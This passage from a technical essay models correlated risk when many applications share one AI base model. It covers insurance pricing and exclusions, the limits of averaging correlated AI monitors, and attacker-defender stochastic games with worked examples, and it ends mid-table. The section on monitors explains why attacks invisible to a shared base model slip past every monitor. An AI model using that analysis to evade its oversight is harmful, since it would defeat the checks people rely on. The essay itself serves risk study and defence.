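Böhme and Kataria estimated the two correlations using data from a honeynet, a network of decoy computers that record attacks. Earlier evidence that cyber risks are correlated had been mostly anecdotal, and they presented their own results as rough estimates of the realistic range. Attacks on decoys show when different networks come under attack together, but an insurer needs to know more than that, because the same attack can ruin one firm and fail against another. Estimates from the worms of the early 2000s are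 also of little use for judging base models.

### Idiosyncratic, systematic and systemic risk

*Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) divides cyber risk into three types. Idiosyncratic risks, such as an internal error, affect one firm independently of others. Systematic risks come from vulnerabilities that several firms share, such as a flaw in software they all use. Systemic risks come from contagion between connected systems or from strategic interaction, in which people adjust their actions to what others do.

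In the common-cause model, $s$ describes idiosyncratic risk, while $q$ and $r$ describe systematic risk. The model contains no systemic risk, because no application attacks another and the attacker makes no choices. The suspension of Fable 5 was a systematic event, while contagion between two companies' assistants would be systemic.

An insurer can pool idiosyncratic risks by selling many policies. For systematic risks, Awiszus and colleagues suggest a model in which the rate of incidents varies randomly with factors that all firms share, such as the discovery of an exploit in common software. Given those factors, incidents at different firms are independent, as in the common-cause model. Unlike that model, this one runs in continuous time, so an exploit can raise the rate for several months until developers repair the flaw, and a bad month is more likely to be followed by another. Awiszus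 and colleagues cite a 2021 statistical analysis that found such dependence over time in the number of attacks.

Insurers also find it hard to limit their exposure to systematic cyber risks. A flood insurer can avoid selling too many policies in one valley, but cyber risks have no such simple geographical boundary. A bakery in Lisbon and a law firm in Toronto may depend on the same base model without the insurer, or even the two firms, knowing it.

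Systemic risks need different methods because the connections between systems matter. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve staff members, studies contagion among AI agents. The crucial quantity is the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each compromised agent compromises. If the ratio is 0.5, one initial compromise leads to about two compromised agents in total, including the first. At 0.9, the total is about ten. Above 1, an outbreak can spread to a large fraction of all the agents. Segmenting the network lowers the ratio, and so does using different models if the exploit doesn't work on all of them.

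Awiszus and colleagues' categories of systematic and systemic risk overlap when attackers choose their targets. A flaw in a shared base is a systematic risk, but if an attacker looks for flaws in that base because many firms use it, the risk also has a strategic element, which Awiszus and colleagues would class as systemic. The common-cause model can describe the damage from such an attack, but it cannot predict how $q$ would change if half of the firms moved to another base.

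### Why adding monitors stops helping

Correlation also limits how much developers can gain by checking an application with several monitors. Here, a monitor is a model that reads what an application does and scores how suspicious it looks. Each score contains some error, and averaging the scores of many monitors should cancel much of it. Suppose $m$ monitors have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

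$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)\rho\sigma^2.$$

As $m$ grows, the first term disappears and the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. Enough independent monitors ($\rho = 0$) can make the error as small as anyone likes. With a correlation of 0.5, two monitors reduce the variance to 75% of a single monitor's, ten reduce it to 55%, and no number can reduce it below 50%, which is what two independent monitors would achieve. In general, any number of monitors with correlation $\rho$ reduces the variance by at most as much as $1/\rho$ independent ones would.

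Monitors that share a base model are likely to be highly correlated, which is another reason to add a different kind of check instead. Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar limit on detection and compare it to the effect of a monoculture on losses.

Averaging also doesn't remove an error that all the monitors make every time. A developer could instead raise the alarm whenever any monitor flags something, but attacks that no monitor detects would still get through. Suppose that 10% of attacks are invisible to every monitor on a given base, and that each monitor independently misses 10% of the rest. One monitor would miss 19% of attacks, two would miss 10.9%, and a thousand would still miss 10%. A thousand monitors would also raise many more false alarms.

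### What insurers and financial supervisors have said

In November 2025, three large US insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, were asking regulators for permission to limit their exposure to AI. TechRepublic's *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage* (2025) reports that the requests concerned claims arising from AI agents and chatbots, and that some executives feared a single large failure could cause a mass of claims. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which cites the Financial Times, says that costly public incidents had made correlated losses the top concern in the industry's risk models.

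According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, the insurers cited recent lawsuits as well as correlation, and AIG told regulators in Illinois that claims related to generative AI would probably increase. An increase in ordinary claims is a different problem from a shared flaw, and an insurer can cover it by charging more.

WR Berkley's proposed exclusion, the broadest described, would reportedly apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI. It would remove the systematic risk, but also idiosyncratic losses that insurers can pool, such as those from one company's badly configured chatbot. Insurers could instead cap the total they pay across all policies for any one exploit of a base model. In the example with 100 policies of $1 million, a $20 million cap would reduce the capital needed for a 99% chance of paying all valid claims from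 $80 million to $20 million. Policyholders would keep full cover for their own faults, but would recover only about a quarter of their losses after an exploit of the shared base model.

Böhme, Laube and Riek foresaw this difficulty with cloud computing, where many firms depend on a few suppliers. Insurers could exclude failures of a shared supplier, but their policies would then be much less attractive to the firms that depend on it. Insurers could also try to recover their payouts from the supplier, but a large event would soon exhaust its capital. They also saw a possible benefit. If insurers priced the risk accurately, firms with less common technology would pay lower premiums. This would give firms a reason to diversify and partly correct the market's tendency to produce too little variety.

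*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that insurers should encourage the insured to manage risk better instead of relying on exclusions. In the common-cause model, the benefit depends on which kind of risk management they encourage. Limiting what an application can do when its base model fails reduces $r$, and so reduces losses in the worst years. Training staff and correcting configuration mistakes reduces $s$, which has no effect on losses in those years.

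Insurers could also pass on what they learn from claims. Woods and Simpson simulated firms that share the same vulnerabilities but can choose which to guard, facing an attacker who always uses the cheapest unguarded one. Sharing claims information increased all firms' net revenue, but only when their defences were diverse, because an attack on one firm then revealed a danger to the others and the insurer could warn them in time. Firms with identical defences all suffered the same attack and learned the same lesson from it. This suggests that varying the application layers has some value even when the base model is the same. The simulation assumes that a given flaw costs the same to exploit at every firm, which makes one firm's experience more useful to the others than it might be in practice.

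Nagaraj and Lee make the most direct supervisory case for limiting dependence on a shared model, though they write in their own names and not for the Federal Reserve. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in a chosen fraction of the worst cases. In the common-cause example, an average of about 80% of applications fail in the worst 2% of years, whether there are a thousand applications or a million. If the applications were independent, that figure would approach 2.58% as their number grew. They prove a general version of this result and conclude that regulators should limit shared dependence on any one model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the risk.

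Two of their other results complicate that advice. Agents that run on different models can still fail together if they rely more on each other's judgement in a crisis, so diversifying the models would not be enough. Their claim that only prevention works against irreversible harm assumes that a reviewer can never stop the harmful action in time. They acknowledge that review can partly replace prevention if it sometimes succeeds.

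Their numerical values are illustrative, and they describe estimating the real values as the central open problem. Even perfect records of past losses may be a poor guide to the risk. If the true value of $q$ were 2% a year, the chance of seeing no exploit of the base model in 20 years would be 67%. A supervisor whose records contained no such exploit would see about one application in a hundred compromised each year and estimate each application's annual risk at 1%, less than half of the true 2.58%.

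## Stochastic games between an attacker and a defender on a network

The common-cause model assigns each base model a fixed yearly chance of being exploited. But an attacker who chooses targets will consider how people defend them, so that chance can change as soon as a defender acts on it.

The two-site game shows how much a defender can lose by ignoring this. In equilibrium, four out of five attacks target B. Suppose a new defender treats those past frequencies as fixed. Guarding either site then seems equally good, so the defender always guards B, where most of the attacks have been. Once the attacker notices, it attacks only A, and the defender loses 4 a round instead of 0.8.

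Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz (2012) write in *Interdependent Defense Games* that deliberate attacks are rare, which makes their probability very hard to estimate from records. If a model includes the attacker's choice, the modeller can derive the probability of each attack from the equilibrium instead of assuming it. The modeller must still supply the attacker's gain from each target and the cost of an attack, and those figures may also be guesses.

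The two-site game also starts afresh every round. On a real network, an attacker who controls one system may find the next one easier to break into, and a defender who detects the attack may be able to restore everything. A stochastic game can include these consequences because it has many stages, and the players' actions set the probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

### Shapley's stochastic game

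Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in a 1953 paper, *Stochastic Games*. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe them as the first general dynamic model of a game.

The game has a finite number of states, and both players know which one they are in. In a security game, a state might be a list of the computers that the attacker controls. At each stage, the attacker chooses an action $i$ and the defender an action $j$ at the same time. In state $k$, the attacker then gains $a_k(i,j)$, which the defender loses. The game moves to state $l$ with probability $p_{kl}(i,j)$, where $l$ may be the same state again, and it ends with probability

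$$e_k(i,j) = 1 - \sum_l p_{kl}(i,j).$$

Shapley required this chance of ending to be positive in every state and for every pair of actions, so the game is certain to end and the attacker's expected total gain is finite. If $e$ is the smallest chance of ending and $M$ the largest payoff at any stage, the expected total is at most $M + (1-e)M + (1-e)^2M + \dots = M/e$.

Let $v_k$ be the value of the game when it starts in state $k$. Players who knew the values of all the states could treat the current stage as an ordinary one-round game. Each entry in its table would be today's payoff plus the expected value of whatever comes next. The values must therefore satisfy

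$$v_k = \text{val}\left[a_k(i,j) + \sum_l p_{kl}(i,j)\,v_l\right],$$

where val means the value of the one-round game with those entries.

The unknown values appear on both sides of this equation, but one can find them by repeated substitution. One starts with any guess, such as zero for every state, calculates the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next guess. For example, suppose two players repeat the two-site game, which has a 20% chance of ending after each round, whatever they do. There is only one state, one round is worth 0.8, and the chance of continuing is 80%, so $v = 0.8 + 0.8v$, which gives $v = 4$. Starting from zero, substitution gives 0.8, 1.44, then 1.952. The error starts at 4 and shrinks by a fifth each time.

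*Shapley's Stochastic Games*, seminar notes by Kalogiannis (2021), explains why this always works. If no entry in a one-round game changes by more than $d$, neither does the game's value, because each player could keep the old strategy and be at most $d$ worse off. Now take two guesses at the values of the states that differ by at most $d$. The equation multiplies the guesses by transition probabilities that add up to at most $1-e$, so the entries, and therefore the new values, differ by at most $(1-e)d$. Each substitution multiplies the gap between the guesses by at most $1-e$, so all guesses converge to the same solution. A second solution is impossible, because substitution would leave both solutions unchanged and yet have to bring them closer together.

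### Stationary strategies and time-homogeneous games

A player could base each choice on everything that has happened so far, but a stationary strategy fixes one mixed strategy for each state, which the player uses whenever the game is in that state. In Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, a strategy $\sigma$ assigns probabilities to a player's actions after every possible history, and it is stationary if $\sigma(k_1, i_1, j_1, \dots, k_t)$ depends only on $k_t$, the current state. A Markov strategy may also depend on the date $t$, but on nothing else.

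A time-homogeneous game is a stochastic game whose states, available actions, payoffs and transition probabilities never change. If the players return to a state after 500 stages, they face the same payoffs and transition probabilities as before. "Stationary" describes a player's strategy rather than the game. A defender can change strategy daily in a time-homogeneous game, or play a stationary strategy in a game that changes every week, though that strategy may be a poor one.

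By Shapley's theorem, both players have optimal stationary strategies in a time-homogeneous zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions and a positive chance of ending at every stage. These strategies come from solving the one-round game for each state, using the true value $v_l$ as the payoff for continuing from state $l$. Starting from state $k$, the attacker's strategy guarantees an expected gain of at least $v_k$, and the defender's guarantees an expected loss of at most $v_k$, even against an opponent who remembers every past move.

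At each stage, the attacker's chosen mixed strategy makes the current payoff plus the expected value of the next state at least as large as the value of the current state. Adding this up over $t$ stages shows that the attacker collects at least $v_k$ minus the expected value of the unfinished part of the game. The chance that the game is still going after $t$ stages is at most $(1-e)^t$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, applies to the defender.

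Real attackers may not play this way, and the theorem allows a player to do better than the value against an opponent who makes mistakes, such as a defender whose learning an attacker can exploit. But a stationary defence is easy to check. Neyman explains that a player facing a fixed stationary strategy has a one-player decision problem, with a best solution that needs neither memory nor randomness. A company could therefore calculate the best attack on any proposed defence and see how much it would lose.

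Thuijsman (1992) notes in *Optimality and equilibria in stochastic games* that if the chance of ending is the same everywhere, the game is equivalent to one that never ends but in which players discount the future. A 20% chance of ending has the same effect as giving each stage's gains 80% of the weight of the previous stage's. If the game never ends and the players care only about their long-run average gain, stationary strategies may not be enough. In the big match, a game from 1957, one player can't get close to the value without taking account of what the opponent has done.

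Sorin shows in *Discounted Stochastic Games* that players in a game with a fixed number of stages have optimal Markov strategies, but these may depend on how many stages remain. Time-homogeneity, meaning that payoffs and transition probabilities stay constant over time, is also a strong assumption. *Nonstationary nonzero-sum Markov games under a probability criterion* (2025) observes that both usually change in many fields, including real economies.

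### A network of nodes that depend on each other

*Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes* (Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar, 2010) applies Shapley's game to a network under attack. The nodes could be computers, servers or any other parts an attacker can take over. The model uses two influence networks, weighted graphs whose edges represent how much one node's value or safety depends on another node.

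For value, each node $j$ begins with an independent value $s_j$. The influence matrix then credits a share $w_{ij}$ of it to node $i$, and the shares of each node's value add up to 1. Node $i$'s effective value is the total credited to it:

$$x_i = \sum_j w_{ij}s_j.$$

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with a mobile phone network in which one controller runs several transmitter stations. If a station fails, only its own callers lose service, but if the controller fails, callers at every station do. So one might credit 0.7 of each station's value to the controller and leave 0.3 with the station.

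Their worked example has three nodes with independent values of 10, 10 and 20. The table shows where the influence matrix credits that value.

| Credited to | From node 1's 10 | From node 2's 10 | From node 3's 20 | Effective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Node 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Node 3 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 22 |

Node 2 keeps 7 of its original 10, while 2 goes to node 1 and 1 to node 3. The effective values are 11, 7 and 22, which still add up to 40 because the matrix only redistributes value.

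The support matrix describes how vulnerable the nodes are. Its entry $h_{ij}$ is the support that node $i$ gives node $j$ against attack, and a node can also support itself. Node $j$'s total support $h_j$, which lies between 0 and 1, is the sum of these entries over all nodes that have not been compromised. If a supporting node is compromised, $h_j$ drops and an attack on node $j$ becomes more likely to succeed. For example, data stolen from one office workstation can help an attacker break into the others.

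The chance of success falls in a straight line as support rises. In the three-node example, an attack on node $j$ succeeds with probability

$$0.7 - 0.3h_j \ \text{ if nobody guards it,} \qquad 0.5 - 0.3h_j \ \text{ if the defender does.}$$

Node 1 starts with full support, of which 0.7 is its own, 0.2 comes from node 2 and 0.1 from node 3. An unguarded attack on it succeeds 40% of the time. If both other nodes fall, the success rate rises to 49%.

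At each stage, the attacker attacks one node or none, and the defender guards one node or none. If an attack succeeds, the node falls and the attacker gains its effective value. If it fails, the defender has a 30% chance of stopping the attacker for good, which ends the game. Once any node has fallen, the defender also has a 20% chance of restoring the whole network after a failed attack, which returns the game to its starting state. Otherwise nothing changes and the attacker can try again.

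### Solving the three-node game

Each of the three nodes is either standing or fallen, so the game has $2^3 = 8$ states. Nguyen and colleagues started with a value of zero for each state and reached an accuracy of 0.0001 after 56 substitutions. Shapley's argument guarantees that accuracy only after 85 substitutions, because in the worst case the chance of the game ending at a given stage is 13.5%.

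With all three nodes standing, the game is worth 19.6 to the attacker. The equilibrium strategies in that state are:

| | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective value | 11 | 7 | 22 |
| Chance that the attacker attacks it | 0.61 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Chance that the defender guards it | 0.07 | 0 | 0.93 |

As in the two-site game, the attacker usually avoids the richest target because the defender usually guards it. Here the attacker also has a second reason, which appears in the one-round game behind these strategies. The next table gives the attacker's expected total, including gains at later stages.

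| | Defender guards node 1 | Defender guards node 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker attacks node 1 | 16.77 | 19.82 |
| Attacker attacks node 3 | 24.09 | 19.27 |

If the defender guards node 3, attacking it anyway brings an immediate gain of 5.06 on average, while attacking node 1 brings only 4.40. But attacking node 1 leaves later gains worth 15.42, compared with 14.21 for node 3, mainly because a successful attack on node 1 leaves the richest node still to be taken. The attacker chooses node 1 six times in ten only because of these later gains. In a one-stage game, the attacker would always attack node 3 and the defender would always guard it.

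Nobody attacks or guards node 2. Even if the defender always leaves it open, an attack there is worth about 18.9 in total, which is less than the 19.6 the attacker can get elsewhere.

The defender gains little from randomising in this state. A defender who always guarded node 3 at the start, and otherwise played the equilibrium, would lose about 20.1, only half a point more. One who always guarded node 1 would lose about 30, so most of the benefit comes from knowing which node to guard. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the probabilities to divide resources, with 93% of the monitoring effort on node 3 and 7% on node 1. That works only if protection is proportional to effort, which might be closer to true for a filter that checks half of its traffic than for a security team at half strength.

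The published values don't quite follow the paper's rules, under which a surviving node loses the part of its value that depended on fallen nodes. Node 2 should therefore be worth 7 when it is the only one left, but the published value for that state is correct only if node 2 is worth its original 10. Applying the rules as written gives a starting value of about 18.8 and barely changes the strategies at the start. The strategies change more after node 1 has fallen. In the published solution, the attacker then targets node 2 about two-thirds of the time, but under the written rules the attacker should always target node 3. A small error in a node's value can therefore reverse the prediction of where the next attack will come.

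### A base model as the hub of the network

A base model and its applications form a network with the same shape as the phone network, with the model in place of the controller. Suppose 29 applications share one base model and each has an independent value of 10. If 0.7 of each application's value depends on the model, the model's effective value is 203 and each application keeps 3. The base model falls when the attacker has a working exploit against it. It also supports the applications, because an attacker without such an exploit must find a fault in each application layer. Suppose 0.6 of an application's support comes from the base model and 0.4 from its own layer. With Nguyen and colleagues' probabilities, the chance of breaking an unguarded application then rises from 40% to 58% when the base model falls.

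The value side of this picture fits a withdrawal reasonably well. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, the applications that depended on it lost most of their usefulness at once and regained it when the model came back. The value side fits an exploit less well, because an exploit usually leaves the base model running and the applications working normally for everyone except the attacker's victims.

A more serious problem is that at most one node can fall at each stage, so the model can't represent one exploit compromising every application at once. After the base falls, the attacker must still take the 29 applications one by one, and each failed attempt has a 50% chance of either ending the game or restoring the network. Even if the defender guards none of them, the attacker breaks fewer than three applications on average before the game ends or the network is restored. The average would be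 the same with a thousand applications. In the common-cause example, by contrast, a single exploit brought down about 80 of 100 applications.

The influence matrix captures part of the shared loss, since 203 of the total 290 is lost immediately when the base falls. But that share is fixed in advance, so the game can't represent one exploit that defeats 5% of applications and another that defeats 90%. Because effective values always add up to the same total, the harm from losing many applications together is never greater than the sum of the separate losses. The game therefore can't represent the example of the 100 hospitals, in which harm grew with the square of the number of failures.

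The support matrix doesn't represent a shared exploit well. If the applications supported one another, the first successful attack would make all the others easier, but support declines in equal steps. If each application drew 0.6 of its support in equal parts from the other 28, the first to fall would raise the risk to an unguarded application only from 40% to 40.6%, and each later fall would add the same small amount. With a shared exploit, nearly all of the increase comes with the first success, because the attacker then has the exploit and learns little from the next few successes.

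Shapley's definition doesn't have this limit because it allows a move from any state to any other. A successful attack on the base model could therefore move the game directly to a state in which 20 applications are compromised. Modellers would have to replace Nguyen and colleagues' rules for transitions and payoffs, but could keep the theorem and the solution method.

The repair rule restores every node at once, which resembles a provider fixing a hosted model but not users replacing their copies of an open-weight model at different times.

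### Reducing the number of states

A network of $n$ nodes has $2^n$ states, because each node is either standing or fallen. The base model and its 29 applications therefore have 1,073,741,824 states, and every substitution requires solving a one-round game for each state. Ten more applications would multiply the number of states by 1,024.

Treating the applications as interchangeable reduces the number of states to 60. If all 29 have the same value and the same defences, it matters only how many have fallen, not which ones. A state then records whether the base has fallen (two possibilities) and how many applications have fallen (30 possibilities). The actions also become simpler, because the attacker chooses only between attacking the base, attacking a standing application and doing nothing.

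Treating the applications as interchangeable loses nothing if they really are identical, because the attacker and the defender can each pick among the standing ones at random without doing worse. In practice, a bank's assistant offers more to steal than a translation tool, and one developer's filters may be much better than another's. A compromise is to sort the applications into a few kinds and count how many of each are still standing. With three kinds, of ten, ten and nine applications, there are $2 \times 11 \times 11 \times 10 = 2{,}420$ states, which a computer can still handle easily.

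### When the provider and the developers defend separately

Nguyen and colleagues assume a single defender who chooses what to guard across the whole network and bears every loss. But a base model's provider and the developers who build on it are separate companies, each of which pays for its own protection and cares mainly about its own losses.

In Chan and colleagues' interdependent defence games, each site has its own defender. The games build on work by the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, who studied airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. An airline can check its own passengers' bags but can't practically check all those arriving on connecting flights from other airlines. It may therefore pay for screening and still lose an aircraft to a bomb that another airline let through. Kunreuther and Heal treated the chance that someone plants a bomb as fixed, whereas Chan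 and colleagues added an attacker who chooses the target.

Each site $i$ decides whether to invest in protection at a cost $C_i$. If the attacker strikes an unprotected site $i$, the site suffers a loss $L_i$ with probability $\hat{p}_i$, and the harm passes to site $j$ instead with probability $\hat{q}_{ij}$. Protection stops direct attacks, but in the version that Chan and colleagues solve completely, it does not stop harm passed on from other sites. That version also assumes that the attacker strikes at most one site and that harm passes on only once.

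If the attacker strikes site $i$ with probability $y_i$, protection saves its owner $y_i\hat{p}_iL_i$ on average. The owner therefore invests if $y_i$ is above the threshold

$$\hat{\Delta}_i = \frac{C_i}{\hat{p}_iL_i}$$

and doesn't if $y_i$ is below it. Harm from other sites plays no part in this decision, because investing can't prevent it.

The game has no equilibrium in which every player makes a fixed choice. A site that was certain of an attack would protect itself, and the attacker would then go elsewhere or give up. If the attacker gave up, no site would pay for protection, and attacking would be worthwhile again.

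The main result is a complete description of the mixed equilibria and a method for finding them all. The method ranks the sites by how much the attacker would gain from each if it were unprotected, including the harm passed on to others and subtracting the cost of the attack. Starting from the top, it gives each site an attack probability equal to its threshold until the probabilities add up to 1, with the last site to be attacked getting whatever remains. Sites ranked above that one protect themselves just often enough to be no better as targets, and sites below it don't invest at all. If the thresholds of all the sites add up to less than 1, the attacker sometimes attacks nobody. Most of the computation is sorting, so the method is fast even for many thousands of sites.

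In an invented example, a base model provider and four application developers can each buy protection for 2, and an attack costs the attacker 1. A direct attack on an unprotected application has a 50% chance of causing a loss of 10, so the expected loss is 5. An attack on an unprotected provider has a 20% chance of costing the provider 20, and a 20% chance of costing each of the four developers 10. The expected loss is 4 for the provider and 8 for the developers combined, or 12 in total.

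The provider's threshold is $2/4 = 50\%$, so the attacker attacks it half of the time and divides the other half among the applications. No application is attacked more often than its threshold of 40%, so the developers buy no protection. The provider protects itself with probability $7/12$, or about 58%. An attack on it then causes an expected loss of $12 \times 5/12 = 5$, the same as an attack on an application.

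With only two applications, the provider would protect itself just 37.5% of the time. Chan and colleagues find more generally that a site invests in protection more often when it could pass on more harm to others, even though its owner cares only about its own losses. They call this implicit cooperation. It happens because a provider with more customers is a more attractive target, so it has to protect itself more often to deter the attacker.

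The result depends on Chan and colleagues' assumption that every site would find protection worth buying if it knew it was the target, which may not hold for a real provider. Suppose the provider's own loss is 8 instead of 20. Even if an attack is certain, its expected loss is 1.6, less than the 2 that protection costs, so it never invests. The attacker always targets it, and the five companies together lose 9.6 on average, of which the developers bear 8. A single owner of all five would protect the provider about 48% of the time and reduce the total cost, including protection, to about 6. In such a case, a model with one defender greatly overestimates how well the companies will defend themselves.

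Interdependent defence games represent a shared exploit no better than Nguyen and colleagues' model does. An attack either harms the site it strikes or passes to another, "but never both", and the probabilities $\hat{p}_i$ and $\hat{q}_{ij}$ for each site can't add up to more than 1. This restriction makes sense for a bomb, which can explode only once, but it means that an attack on the provider harms at most one of the five companies. If the provider had a thousand customers, the average chance of harm to each could be no more than one in a thousand, whereas a real exploit might harm hundreds at once.

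Chan and colleagues also tested games in which protection blocks most of the harm passed on by others. They used a map of the internet with 27,106 networks and 100,402 links, and searched for equilibria by having the players adjust their strategies step by step. In one game with fixed costs and losses, no network bought protection, even though it cost only a thousandth of the loss from a successful attack. The attacker spread the attacks over so many networks that the risk to each was too small to justify protection. The most likely targets were networks at the edge of the map, which had few or no links for passing on harm. In games with random costs, the results also differed from the theory for cases where protection can't block harm passed on by others. The finding that sites with more dependants invest more may therefore not carry over to application layers that can stop some of the harm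 that comes through the base model.

These games have a single round, so they leave out the gradual spread and repair that a stochastic game describes. A stochastic game can have several defenders, and *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with proving that an equilibrium in stationary strategies still exists. But Sorin's proof of this result can't rely on the error shrinking, as Shapley's method does, so repeated substitution is no longer guaranteed to reach an answer. The game may also have several equilibria with different losses for each company, in which case it has no single value.

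## A worked game for one base model and ten applications

Nguyen and colleagues' network can't represent a shared exploit because the attacker has to compromise the applications one at a time. The game below uses invented numbers and has only two states, but in one of them a single exploit harms every application in the same month.

### The rules

Ten applications run on one base model. One attacker and one defender play month by month, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The game is in the healthy state when the attacker has no working exploit against the base model, and in the exploited state when the attacker has one.

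In a healthy month, the attacker works on either the base model or the application layer of one product. At the same time, the defender guards either the base model or the application layers. Guarding the layers covers all ten products, as a shared monitoring team might.

| | Defender guards the layers | Defender guards the base |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker works on a layer | Gains 0.2 | Gains 0.5 |
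| Attacker works on the base | Gains nothing yet, 10% chance of finding an exploit | Gains nothing yet, 4% chance of finding an exploit |

In an exploited month, neither player has a choice. Each application loses 0.5, the same as one product loses when its layer is attacked while unguarded, so the ten lose 5 in total. The provider then closes the exploit with probability 0.5, which returns the game to the healthy state.

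After each month, in either state, the game continues with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends, so it lasts ten months on average. Because the game can end after any month, Shapley's theorem applies, so each state has exactly one value and both players have optimal stationary strategies.

### The equations

Let $V_H$ be the attacker's expected total gain from the healthy state and $V_E$ the expected total from the exploited state. With $n$ applications on the base,

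$$V_E = 0.5n + 0.9(0.5V_E + 0.5V_H).$$

The first term is this month's loss. The rest is the expected value of next month's state, multiplied by the chance that there is a next month. Collecting the $V_E$ terms gives $0.55V_E = 0.5n + 0.45V_H$. The attacker cares about how much an exploit improves on the healthy state, so it helps to work with the difference:

$$D = V_E - V_H = \frac{0.5n - 0.1V_H}{0.55}.$$

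An attack on a layer earns 0.2 or 0.5, and the game then stays in the healthy state, which is worth $0.9V_H$ after allowing for the chance of ending. An attack on an unguarded base earns

$$0.9(0.10V_E + 0.90V_H) = 0.9V_H + 0.09D,$$

and an attack on a guarded base earns $0.9V_H + 0.036D$. All four outcomes contain $0.9V_H$, so one can subtract it throughout:

$$0.1V_H = \text{val}\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.5 \\ 0.09D & 0.036D \end{bmatrix}.$$

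The attacker chooses the row, attacking either a layer (upper) or the base (lower). The defender chooses the column, guarding either the layers (left) or the base (right).

### Solving the game for ten applications

Let $p$ be the probability that the defender guards the base. An attack on a layer then earns $0.2 + 0.3p$ on average, and an attack on the base earns $D(0.09 - 0.054p)$. As in the two-site game, the defender makes the two equal:

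$$0.2 + 0.3p = D(0.09 - 0.054p).$$

The left-hand side is also $0.1V_H$. Putting it into the formula for $D$ with $n = 10$ gives $D = (4.8 - 0.3p)/0.55$, and substituting that into the equation leaves only $p$:

$$0.0162p^2 - 0.4512p + 0.322 = 0.$$

The solutions are 0.733 and about 27. Only 0.733 can be a probability, so the defender guards the base 73% of the time. Setting $p = 0.733$ gives $V_H = 2 + 3p = 4.20$, $D = 8.33$ and $V_E = 12.53$.

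Now let $q$ be the probability that the attacker works on the base. If the defender moves the guard from the layers to the base, attacks on the layers earn $0.3(1-q)$ more and attacks on the base earn $0.054Dq$ less. The defender is willing to randomise only if these cancel, so

$$q = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.054D} = 0.40.$$

Restoring the $0.9V_H$ to each entry gives the attacker's expected total from each pair of choices.

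| | Defender guards the layers | Defender guards the base |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker works on a layer | 3.98 | 4.28 |
| Attacker works on the base | 4.53 | 4.08 |

These differences look small because each entry also includes the losses from all later months, but they add up when a defender repeats a mistake. A defender who always guarded the base would lose 5.00 in total, because the attacker would take 0.5 from an unguarded layer every month, and one who always guarded the layers would lose 7.03.

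### Giving each application its own base

Suppose the ten applications run on ten different base models, but there is still only one attacker and one defender. An exploit now causes a loss of 0.5 a month instead of 5. If the defender always guards the layers, an attack on a layer earns 0.2 a month, for a total of $0.2/0.1 = 2.00$. An exploit would improve the attacker's position by only $D = (0.5 - 0.2)/0.55 = 0.55$. Working on an unguarded base is therefore worth $0.09 \times 0.55$, or about 0.05 a month, a quarter of what a guarded layer yields.

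So the attacker never attacks a base, the defender never needs to guard one, and the value is 2.00, less than half of the 4.20 with a shared base. This wouldn't change if the attacker could keep attacking layers while an exploit is open, because work on a base would then be worth about 0.08 a month.

The case of two bases with five applications each falls in between. If the defender can guard only one base at a time, and at most one exploit is open at once, the same calculation gives a value of 3.16.

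Much of the saving depends on assuming that one guard protects all the layers. If the defender can watch only one layer at a time, an attacker who picks a layer at random finds it unguarded at least nine times in ten, so attacks on layers earn 0.47 a month even when the defender is guarding one. The value is then 4.87 with a shared base and 4.70 with separate ones. Diversifying the bases lowers the value by less than 4% because the layers are such easy targets that the attacker works on the shared base only 6% of the time.

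### Why the attacker's share falls as the prize grows

Changing the number of applications on a single base changes both players' strategies.

| Applications on the base | Value $V_H$ | Defender guards the base | Attacker works on the base | Chance per healthy month of an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 2.08 | 3% | 70% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 2.94 | 31% | 58% | 4.7% |
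| 10 | 4.20 | 73% | 40% | 2.2% |
| 16 | 4.97 | 99% | 29% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 6.14 | 100% | 100% | 4.0% |

As the number of applications rises from three to sixteen, the base becomes a more valuable target, but the attacker works on it less often. This happens because, as in the two-site game, a more valuable target is worth guarding even if attacks on it are less frequent. Suppose the number of applications rose from five to ten and the attacker kept working on the base 58% of the time. The defender would then guard the base every month, and the attacker would do better to switch to the layers.

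This stops at seventeen applications, when the exploit is so valuable that the attacker gains more from working on a fully guarded base than from attacking an unguarded layer. The defender cannot make a layer more attractive than it is when unguarded, so both players choose the base every month. With twenty applications, a guarded base is worth $0.036D = 0.61$ a month to the attacker, compared with 0.5 for an unguarded layer.

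The common-cause model kept the chance of an exploit fixed, but in this game it changes, as the last column of the table shows. It falls by more than four-fifths between three applications and sixteen because the defender responds to the growing danger, and it more than triples once the attacker is no longer deterred. A supervisor who saw few exploits of a popular base model might therefore wrongly conclude that it didn't need guarding, when good guarding may be the reason exploits were rare.

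### Closing the exploit faster

In the game, a provider that can patch a hosted model centrally has a higher chance of closing the exploit each month. If that chance is $r$, the 0.55 in the formula for $D$ becomes $0.1 + 0.9r$, and the remaining steps are the same.

| Monthly chance of closing the exploit | Average time open | Value $V_H$ | Defender guards the base | Attacker works on the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
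| 0.1 | 10 months | 7.96 | 100% | 100% |
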